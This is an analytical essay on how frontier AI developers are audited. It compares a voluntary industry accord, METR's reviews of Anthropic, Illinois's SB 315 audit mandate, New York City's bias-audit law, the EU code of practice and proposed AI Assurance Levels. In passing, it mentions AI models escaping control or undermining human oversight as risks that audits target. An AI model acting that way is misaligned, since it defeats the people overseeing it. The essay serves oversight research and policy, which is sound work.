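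Evaluators also have a common standard, AEF-1, drawn up by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations. Among other things, it requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argued that the standard overlooks recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, is too lenient about family and friends, and can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. If he is right about job offers, the omission is serious, because a developer can multiply an evaluator's salary. Even so, AEF-1 contains more on independence than the accord does.

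Neither the policy nor the standard gives anyone oversight of METR. No accreditation body observes its evaluators at work, as happens with ISO certifiers, and no equivalent of the PCAOB reviews its files. Readers and critics check what it publishes, but they can't see what Anthropic redacted. A rival evaluator could review METR's work, but the field is so small that the two might share donors, former colleagues or a building. Rajiv Dattani, one of AIUC's founders, is also on METR's board.

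METR has published findings that an evaluator trying only to please Anthropic probably wouldn't have published, which is some evidence of its independence. In a May review, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the report. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

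But the November review also agreed that catastrophic risk was low, as METR's reviews of October 2025 and October 2026 had. METR may have been right each time. It has not yet published a review that rates a risk as high when Anthropic rates it as low. Desai's hard case is a serious finding that the developer disputes. A company can accept criticism of a method more easily than a conclusion that might delay a product.

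### What an assurance firm would have done

An accounting firm would have started with the facts in Anthropic's report. One section describes a review that takes place before staff can use a new model internally. The accountants would have asked for a list of every model that entered internal use between February and July and the dated record of each review. If any review was dated after its model entered use, they would have found a problem that METR couldn't have seen, because METR read only Anthropic's description of the process.

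The firm would have followed its profession's rules on independence, kept working papers for a peer reviewer to inspect, and refused to let the client rewrite its opinion. It would also have charged a fee, probably a large one, and hoped to be hired again the next year. Its report might not have reached the public either. A SOC 2 report usually goes only to customers, and a company that dislikes the result can withhold it, which has much the same effect as Anthropic's veto over METR.

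The firm would have struggled with METR's main question. Accountants may give formal assurance only when there are suitable criteria, and nobody has agreed criteria for whether the risk from a misaligned model is low. They could confirm that Anthropic ran a test on 3 June and reported the score correctly, but not that a model that behaved well in the test would behave well elsewhere. An accountant also can't sign a "best guess", whereas METR could offer one and explain how little evidence supported it.

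Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the difficulty isn't limited to accountants. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued that the science isn't yet advanced enough to support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". There are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly confirm or refute. Cotra therefore thinks outsiders should for now concentrate on getting the evidence published so that researchers can argue about it. This is a modest position for someone at an evaluator, because it applies equally to METR's own conclusions.

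The signatories could still bring in accountants without waiting for the science. Some questions have definite answers, such as whether a safety review happened before a model went into use, and METR's judgment would be worth more if somebody had already checked the facts it relied on. Anthropic could try this, as it also works with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. However, large consultancies often sell AI developers' products to their own clients, so such a firm would need to disclose business ties that METR doesn't have.

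## The Illinois law that requires audits of AI developers

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, often known by its bill number, SB 315, requires independent audits of whether AI developers kept their own safety promises. Auditors can check this without first settling how dangerous the models are. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first in any state to mandate such audits. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

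### Which developers need an auditor

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers". To qualify as one, a company must have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), counting any later fine-tuning. The company and its affiliates must also have had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

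Few companies qualify today because only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold, but analysts expect about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The firm also reads the act as covering any developer whose models people in Illinois can use, wherever the developer is based.

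Most of the accord's six signatories are probably covered. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as likely to be affected, and *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) adds Meta. SpaceX is very likely covered too, since the research group Epoch AI has estimated that its AI division, xAI, used several times 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4. Nvidia earns far more than $500 million, but it mainly sells chips, and it isn't clear whether any of the models it trains crosses the computing threshold.

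### What the auditor examines

From 2028, each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Under the act, a risk is catastrophic if, in a single incident, a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model would have to contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

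The auditor checks whether the developer complied with section 10 of the act. This section requires the developer to follow its framework and publish a report with each new model, and it bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a framework commits the company to testing whether each model can help with biological weapons before staff use it widely, the auditor can compare the date of each test with the date staff got access.

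If the framework says only that the company "may" run such tests, the auditor has almost nothing to check. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), which defends the act, warns that several developers' existing frameworks contain commitments like this. It also calls the audit relatively modest, because the auditor doesn't have to judge what a model can do or whether the safeguards are good enough. A developer could therefore make its audit easier by promising less, though it would have to do so publicly in its framework.

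The auditor has some room to comment on design, because its report must include "a detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls. Oddly, the required audit doesn't cover the duty to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours, because that duty is in section 15. An auditor would check whether the company followed its own procedure for responding to incidents, but wouldn't have to check whether it reported them to the state.

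### The two auditor clauses

| | The accord | The Illinois act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may do the work | An "independent external auditor or evaluator" | A third party with "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety |
| Ties and payments it bars | None by name | A financial interest of either party in the other; pay that depends on the result |
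| What the outsider checks | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Compliance with section 10, plus internal controls |
| Access | Whatever the contract allows | All materials "reasonably necessary" |
| Who gets the findings | A committee of the developer's board | The developer, then the public and two state offices, with redactions |
| Penalty for having no audit | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
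| Who checks the auditor | Nobody | Nobody |

Desai complained that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The Illinois law addresses each of these points, but only partly.

The act's qualification rules partly combine Desai's two professions. An accounting firm could qualify if it had worked with people who understand frontier model safety. But the act requires no examination, licence or minimum number of years, so a firm that once hired a model tester for a month could argue that it had the experience.

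How independent an auditor must be depends largely on the meaning of "financial interest", which the act doesn't define. An auditor that owns shares in the developer clearly has one. A consulting contract is less clear, because a firm's lawyers could argue that selling services to a company doesn't give the firm a financial interest *in* the company. The act lets the developer pay the auditor for its audit, which supports that argument. If the argument succeeded, the firm in Desai's example could still audit the controls it had helped design. US law forbids the equivalent at listed companies much more clearly, by naming the services an auditor may not sell to a company it audits.

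The act requires audits to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean their own profession's standards, which come with detailed rules on independence. A court that read the phrase this way could impose much stricter limits on consulting work and family ties. Lawmakers probably didn't mean this, since they let organisations that aren't accounting firms do the audits.

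The act relies on disclosure to deal with conflicts of interest other than financial ones. The audit report must describe the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts and list any conflicts of the people who took part. Someone who had left the developer a month earlier could therefore join the audit, as long as the report mentioned it. Desai wants relevant commercial relationships disclosed before work begins, when a client or regulator could still object, whereas in Illinois the public would learn of them after the auditor had finished.

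The ban on results-based pay removes the most blatant pressure on the auditor, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year. The act doesn't give that choice to a board committee or limit how many years the same person may lead the audit.

### Access without notes

An Illinois auditor would have a legal right to evidence that outside reviewers now have to negotiate for. It could demand unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, along with test results, approval records and anything else it reasonably needed. The term "materials" may not include access to the model itself or interviews with staff, though the records may be enough for a compliance audit.

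In return, the developer may impose security rules. It can make the auditor read documents on its premises, restrict note-taking, and forbid the auditor to copy, keep or remove anything. These rules are reasonable because an auditor's laptop could be a target for theft if it held details of how a frontier developer protects its models.

These rules also make it harder to check the auditor. Inspectors check financial auditors by reviewing their files. If an AI auditor leaves the developer's premises without notes, an inspector can't later see whether the evidence supported the auditor's conclusions. The developer could solve this by storing the auditor's working papers securely there, but the act doesn't require it to.

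### What becomes public

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website. Besides the material on conflicts and controls, the report has to contain:

- a statement of whether the developer substantially complied with section 10;
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations;
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed;
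- a list of the people involved and the signature of the lead auditor.

Under the Illinois law, a developer can't suppress an audit report it dislikes. It could do so under the accord, and Anthropic had a similar veto over METR's October review. Readers should also normally be able to see who did the audit, which the White House's December commitments don't guarantee.

The developer chooses the redactions and may remove what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as those concerns allow, it must describe what it removed and why. These grounds are broad, and a finding that a safeguard against hackers doesn't work could easily fall under two of them.

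Two state offices, the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, also receive the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the act again allows redactions. The act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records law, which suggests lawmakers expected officials to obtain some. However, the audit clause doesn't require developers to provide them.

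The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a developer that hired its auditor in December 2028 might not publish its first report until well into 2029.

### Who would notice a bad auditor

No organization approves auditors before they start or inspects their work afterwards. The emergency management agency gets the reports, but the act gives it no power to reject an auditor. The NYU centre suggests that the agency publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. Such guidance would help honest firms and give critics something to cite.

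The attorney general comes closest to being a check on auditors. A developer that fails to have an independent audit "as required" faces a civil penalty, so the attorney general could sue and argue that an audit doesn't count if the firm was incompetent or had financial ties to the developer. But somebody would first have to spot the problem from a redacted report, and by then customers would already have relied on it. The act sets no penalty for the auditor, and private citizens can't sue under it.

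The fines are small for large AI developers. The maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer, and most of the likely targets earn many times that threshold, so bad publicity would probably cost them more than the fine.

The penalties may also make a lenient auditor more attractive. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework too, so an auditor that reports a serious deviation gives the attorney general evidence against its client. An unwelcome finding could therefore cost a developer money in Illinois, on top of the embarrassment it would cause under the accord. That strengthens the case for supervising the auditors, but the act doesn't assign anyone to do it.

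### The argument over auditors who don't exist yet

Schweikert describes how the audit clause changed in the state Senate. On 13 May, the Republican leader, John Curran, complained that he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Amendments the following week clarified who may audit and what an audit should include, and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. The amendments drew on requests from the emergency management agency, Senate Republicans, the non-profit Secure AI, and Anthropic. Anthropic, which faces an audit itself, thus helped amend the bill that governs its auditors, although the changes made the clause more demanding. The Senate then passed the bill by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it unanimously, according to Capitol News Illinois.

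Trade associations kept opposing the audit clause. NetChoice (2026) told a House committee that there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for such audits, and that companies would face fines for failing to do something impossible. In NetChoice's letter to the governor, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) asked him to veto the bill or at least strike the clause.

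Three days later, another trade association, CCIA, made the same complaint in *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), using some nearly identical sentences. CCIA warned of "process for process's sake" and asked Illinois to follow Virginia, which has ordered a study of whether independent verification of AI is feasible and whether the state could license the verifiers.

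The opponents were right that the institutions were missing, and Desai would agree with much of their description. But their conclusion is harder to support, because the audit mostly checks whether a company has kept its own published promises, and accountants have long experience with that kind of check. The NYU centre also points out that everyone has until 2028 to prepare, and it expects the law to encourage people to develop the missing expertise and standards. This is plausible, because few people will build an audit firm before it has customers. ISO certification of AI management developed in a similar order, since the first accredited certifier in the United States was working before the special rules for such certifiers came out.

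NetChoice had a better point when it warned that audits against vague requirements could become "theater". Some of the requirements it attacked, including a ban on "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and provisions on child safety, are not in the enacted law. The worry still applies to a developer's framework, because the developer decides how precise it is. CCIA's study might have produced a licensing scheme, which Illinois now lacks, but it could have delayed any audit for years.

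Jeremy Kudon, who represents a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, objected that audits were an expensive burden for firms with few or no lawyers. The law's $500 million revenue threshold mostly resolves this objection. Kudon replied that such revenue would seem small as the industry grew, but a company that earns it can presumably still afford an auditor.

AI developers, or at least their representatives, were divided over the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for it, a month after Fortune (2026) had reported them backing different Illinois bills on AI safety. OpenAI said it wanted a national standard focused on the most capable models. In WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, an Anthropic representative said the bill would help set a baseline for "every leading AI developer". Both companies gain if their rivals have to bear the same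 cost. Chamber of Progress, a trade group that lists Google as a partner, opposed the bill, arguing that it would force companies to expose sensitive systems. Its letter doesn't establish what Google itself wanted.

### California and New York

Apart from the audit requirement, Illinois copied much of its law from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws share a core template and calls the audit the most notable addition. California and New York make developers disclose how they use outside assessors, but don't make them hire any. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the Illinois requirement with rules that rely on developers' own documentation and reporting. According to the NYU centre, New York's legislature originally passed a similar audit requirement,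 but it was dropped during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

### Europe's external evaluators

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to testing the model itself. Companies can sign the code to help show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers the most capable models and their "systemic risks", the EU's term for risks of very large-scale harm. Developers that sign promise to have outsiders evaluate a model for these risks, in addition to running their own tests.

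Under the code, an "adequately qualified" independent external evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk concerned, technical skill and experience in evaluating models, and suitable information security. It must also have agreed to protect any commercially confidential information it will see. These requirements are more exact about expertise than the Illinois act, because a specialist in computer security wouldn't automatically qualify to test for biological risks. But the Illinois act is clearer about money, since the code's definition doesn't cover shares, fees or past employment.

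A developer may go without an external evaluator if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the assessment. It may also do so if it looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and failed to appoint one. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

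The second exception addresses the auditor shortage that NetChoice complained about. Illinois has no similar exception, so a developer that can't find an auditor in 2028 will be in breach. The European approach is fairer to a developer that has honestly searched, but it is easier to abuse because a company that would rather not be tested gets to judge whether the applicants are good enough.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI, SpaceX's AI division, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Four of the accord's six signatories, counting SpaceX, have therefore already accepted a written description of a qualified evaluator that they could use for the accord now.

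### Can Illinois supply the accord's missing definition?

The Illinois act will supply part of a definition for the signatories it covers, but not in time for their first contracts. They have promised to hire auditors under the accord by 31 December 2026, and the Illinois duty starts on 1 January 2028. A sensible developer would look for a firm that could do both audits, since a new auditor would have to learn everything again. That firm would need to be competent and have no financial interest in the developer from the start.

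However, a developer doesn't have to combine the two. The act doesn't change what "independent" means in the accord, so a signatory could hire one firm to satisfy Illinois and a friendlier one to report to its board. The two also cover different subjects, so a safeguard missing from the framework might matter a great deal under the accord but receive little attention in the Illinois audit.

A developer couldn't avoid the Illinois audit by following the accord. The act lets companies comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated, but only if it has equivalent rules on audits and incident reporting. The accord is voluntary and has no equivalent rules on incident reporting.

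Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois passed the act despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers. Congress or a court could still block the act before 2028, which would leave the signatories with only the accord's five words.

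## New York City's audits of hiring software

Illinois won't require its first AI audits until 2028, but New York City has required a narrower kind since 2023. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) describes the city's Local Law 144 as the first law to create a system of outside audits for AI. The law covers software that screens job applicants, which is very different from frontier models. But like the accord, it requires an "independent auditor", and there are now several years of evidence on how employers and auditors responded to that requirement.

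### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* applies to employers and employment agencies that use certain software to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city, such as by scoring CVs or recommending whom to interview. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has completed a "bias audit" of it within the past year. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it.

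The law took effect in January 2023, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was still writing the rules and didn't begin enforcing it until 5 July. An employer can be fined up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. The employer, not the software vendor, is responsible for the audit.

The audit is mostly arithmetic. Suppose the software advances 120 of 400 male applicants and 72 of 300 female applicants. The selection rate is 30% for men and 24% for women. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate to get the group's impact ratio, which is 1 for men and 0.8 (24/30) for women. The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women. If the software scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group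 that scored above the median.

The employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website, along with the date it began using the software. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown.

American regulators generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In one example in the city's rules, software that scores applicants for "culture fit" produces an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer with that result would have to publish it but could still use the software under Local Law 144, although other laws against discrimination might prevent that.

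### The city's definition of an independent auditor

The rules define an independent auditor as a person or group "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit's scope. They then rule out anyone who:

- is or was involved in using, developing or distributing the software;
- has an employment relationship with the employer or the vendor at any point during the audit;
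- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in the employer or the vendor at any point during the audit.

A firm that helped develop the software can never audit it, because the city's definition includes the words "is or was". This rules out Desai's example more firmly than the Illinois act does. The definition is weaker on other business between the auditor and its client. It doesn't mention consulting on unrelated subjects, and an employer can hire the same auditor every year.

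The law also requires almost no competence of auditors, who need no degree, licence or experience. The department says in its published FAQ that it keeps no list of approved auditors and that the law doesn't require auditors to get its approval. Unlike the auditors of listed companies, they don't have their files inspected. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave auditors to work out how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A commenter on DCWP's page for the rules, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), argued that the law was bringing auditors into the market as new players and that the city should regulate them too.

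### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audits. They did this in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, searching as a job applicant might and spending up to 30 minutes on each site. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, only 14 had posted an audit.

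These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have sent their notices by email or hidden an audit where the students didn't find it. The sample was also mainly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weaker evidence about shops and warehouses.

The biggest difficulty is that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies. It covers software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software, and only one would need an audit. When the researchers wrote to employers to check their findings, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. All 23 may have been right,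 but outsiders can't check because they can't see how much weight a manager gives a score. The paper's title refers to this situation, in which a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer has complied with the law.

In the audits that employers published, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. The software may have been mostly fair, or employers may have withheld worse results. Auditors interviewed for the companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many tools on the market fell short of the rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad ratio, since a rejected applicant could use it in court. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

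### What auditors said about their own work

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other people working under the law between July 2023 and January 2024. They had sent 42 invitations, and not every auditor with a published report agreed to take part, so the interviews may leave out some of the weaker firms.

The interviewees disagreed about what made someone a legitimate auditor. They cited backgrounds in social statistics, software engineering, human resources and occupational psychology. A software engineer and a psychologist would probably notice different faults in a hiring tool. Many interviewees had audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some thought an auditor shouldn't advise the client, while others sold advice alongside the audit. One argued that working closely with clients improved their data and therefore the audit. That may be true, but Enron's directors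 said something similar about Andersen, the company's auditor.

Some employers had gone further and had one of their own departments do the audit, because they considered a different department independent. They did this even though the city's definition of independence clearly excludes auditors who work for the employer.

Auditors also had trouble getting data. Employers usually lease hiring software from a vendor, which often holds the records an auditor needs but has no duty under the law to hand them over. One auditor described having to be aggressive with a vendor to get them. The same auditor said the guidance on choosing data was so thin that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Some clients had no record of applicants' sex or race. The city forbids auditors to guess these, but interviewees said guessing still happened, often from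 people's names. One client assumed that half its applicants were women.

The interviewees did see some benefits. One said the audits had prompted clients to think about and document how they used AI. Another compared the law to a first pancake, which usually turns out badly but has to come before the better ones.

### Errors in the published audits

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers every audit the researchers could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination. They found 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors, and three firms produced more than half of the reports. In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This contradicts the earlier count less than it seems to, because a single audit can contain dozens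 of ratios.

In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. Suppose that another 100 people applied for the job in the earlier example without stating their sex. If all of them were women and the software rejected them all, the selection rate for women would fall from 24% to 18% (72 of 400), and their impact ratio from 0.8 to 0.6. If the software advanced them all, the women's rate would rise to 43% (172 of 400), and men would have the lower ratio, about 0.7. Neither extreme is likely, but the published figure of 0.8 doesn't show the range of possible ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the reported ratios could fall below 0.8 in the worst case, and 28% under a milder assumption about who the missing applicants were.

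An auditor can't do much about applicants who won't state their race. Other faults were the auditors' own:

- Where an employer has too few real records, the rules allow test data. One audit used scores produced by a random-number function. Random scores can't reveal anything about how the software treats people.
- Some selection rates didn't match the numbers of applicants printed in the same table.
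- In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate as the rules require. Auditors seem to have disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison.
- One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when the sex or race of most applicants was missing. The researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed anyone.

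Even a correct calculation can fail to reveal a disparity in who gets interviewed. If an employer interviews only the top 5% of scorers, that group could be nearly all men even if equal shares of men and women scored above the median. An auditor with hiring experience would probably notice this and add a second calculation, which the rules permit but don't require.

### How the city enforced the law

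In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city had reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

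Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the state's findings concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way employers had posted the results. They write for DCI, which sells bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick's collection, so the firm gains when employers worry about enforcement. The state identified potential problems, and the department might have had good answers to some of them. But the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so the comparison left out every employer that had published nothing.

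The department relied mainly on complaints, which suited this law poorly because applicants rarely know whether software has screened them. Those who did complain might not have got through. When state auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. *Null Compliance* had attributed the department's passivity partly to a lack of power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allowed such investigations and that the department rarely opened them. The department had also made little use of the technical experts in the city's own technology office.

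The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had only acted on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better reviews of bias audits. It refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, and wouldn't commit to a full investigation of the potential violations the state had found.

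That may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, reports that the department has more money and staff and is likely to be more aggressive in enforcement under its commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission and had been in the job for ten months. The paper describes the department's work in general, of which hiring software is a small part. The city has also passed Local Law 25 of 2026, which orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

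### Which of these problems the accord shares

Employers in New York can decide for themselves that the law doesn't apply to them, which probably explains much of the silence there. The accord leaves little room for this, because six named companies signed it and none can plausibly claim that the promise was meant for somebody else. A signatory could still give its auditor a very narrow contract.

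Weak enforcement is a bigger problem for the accord than for New York, where a department could at least issue fines. In the accord's favour, it is much easier for journalists and customers to watch six famous companies than thousands of employers. They would have more information if the companies had to name their auditors.

The shortage of data in New York's audits applies only partly to audits under the accord. Frontier developers hold the records of their own models, so their auditors won't usually have to get them from a separate vendor, and most of the risks the accord names have nothing to do with applicants' sex or race. But a developer could make itself look better by choosing which test results or incident records to show, as easily as an employer could by choosing which rows of data to provide, and the accord gives the auditor no right to ask for the rest.

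The lack of any test of competence matters most. The signatories could copy the city's ban on three kinds of ties into their contracts this month. That would deal with Desai's example, but it wouldn't ensure that an auditor can do the work. New York's rules gave auditors the formula and worked tables, and auditors still made mistakes in division. An auditor judging whether a model's safeguards against biological weapons work will have no formula to follow. Gerchick and colleagues could find the New York errors because employers had to publish their figures, but the accord doesn't require developers to publish any.

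## Proposals for qualifying and supervising AI auditors

New York City specified which ties disqualify an auditor but did not require auditors to be competent. In January 2026, eight months before the accord, a large group of researchers made detailed proposals on both independence and competence for auditors of frontier developers. Their paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have "deep, secure access to non-public information". By this definition, someone who tests a public chatbot without such access isn't auditing its developer, however good the tests are.

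Many of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that would gain from a larger auditing field. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce evaluate models, AIUC sells insurance for AI agents and runs a certification scheme, and UL Solutions tests products commercially. AVERI, Brundage's organisation, campaigns for audits of this kind. Other authors come from universities and from research groups such as GovAI. Apart from Brundage, the authors don't necessarily endorse every claim, and they don't speak for their employers.

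### An audit of the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a finding can be correct about one model and still mislead readers about the developer. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor tests a well-behaved public chatbot and never hears about a riskier model that only employees use.
- The developer relaxes a filter or connects the model to new software a week after the test.
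- A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat helps with them when other software feeds it the task in small steps.
- The company protects its product well but leaves the files of its trained models exposed. A thief could then run a stolen copy without any of the safeguards.

To avoid these mistakes, an auditor may need versions of a model without its safeguards, records of how the company used its computing power, incident reports, meeting notes and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors widen an audit's scope partway through if they found something unexpected. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the company.

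### The four AI Assurance Levels

Some audits need less access than this, so Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with the auditor taking less on trust at each higher level.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the audit could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with its filters on and off, and some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
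| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Several systems in more depth, samples of logs, records of decisions, staff from several departments | Problems in whatever the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inner workings of every model, and any process or decision | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
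| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, tests of the hardware and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are rough estimates, but at these prices a developer that just met Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold would spend at most about 0.12% of its revenue on an AAL-1 audit.

The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, but a customer could easily mistake them for safety ratings. For example, an AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a developer's safeguards were very poor.

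Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot can't help a beginner make a biological weapon. The developer also has a more capable research model that only its employees use, and it hides this model from the auditor.

At AAL-1, the auditor spends three weeks asking the chatbot for dangerous help and reads the developer's description of its safeguards. If the auditor finds nothing alarming, readers can conclude only that this version of the chatbot withstood three weeks of standard tests. A cleverer attacker might still succeed, and the company as a whole might still be unsafe. The report won't cover the research model.

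At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the developer's tests and might discover that staff ran the weapons test five times and reported only the best result. It also checks that the chatbot it tested is the one customers use. The auditor could still miss the research model, because at this level it assumes that the developer isn't actively deceiving it.

At AAL-3, the auditor compares the training the developer has disclosed with the computing power its data centres used. If a third of the computing power is unexplained, the auditor asks why and probably learns about the research model.

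At AAL-4, several independent teams test the chips themselves and visit data centres at short notice, because a determined developer might falsify the computing records. Even a reader who suspected the developer of lying could then be confident that it had no hidden research model and that its safeguards were in place. But the reader still couldn't be sure that the models were harmless, because more access doesn't give an auditor a reliable test for a risk that nobody knows how to measure.

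The accord doesn't require any particular level, so an AAL-1 audit would satisfy it just as an AAL-4 audit would. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. When they wrote, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, though they thought investment might make both possible during 2027. They count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report among the first AAL-1 audits. For its October 2026 review, METR read one document and tested nothing, so that review would probably fall short of AAL-1.

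### Who may audit, and who pays

Under the proposal, an audit firm would have to keep auditing strictly separate from consulting, a rule that should exclude the firm in Desai's example. People moving between developers and auditors would have to wait before starting their new jobs. The firm should also avoid depending heavily on one client. In other fields, a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees is the usual warning sign, but Brundage and colleagues think the limit may have to be higher for AI because there are few frontier developers.

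They make a similar compromise on shares. The lead auditor may not directly own shares in the developer, but other team members may if they disclose them. Likewise, a recent employee of the developer could do a narrow technical task but not lead the audit. They allow this because many experts own shares in AI companies, and excluding them all could leave too few auditors. However, the person who understands the most important test might then be the one with the most money at stake, and the lead auditor might not notice if that person went easy on the developer.

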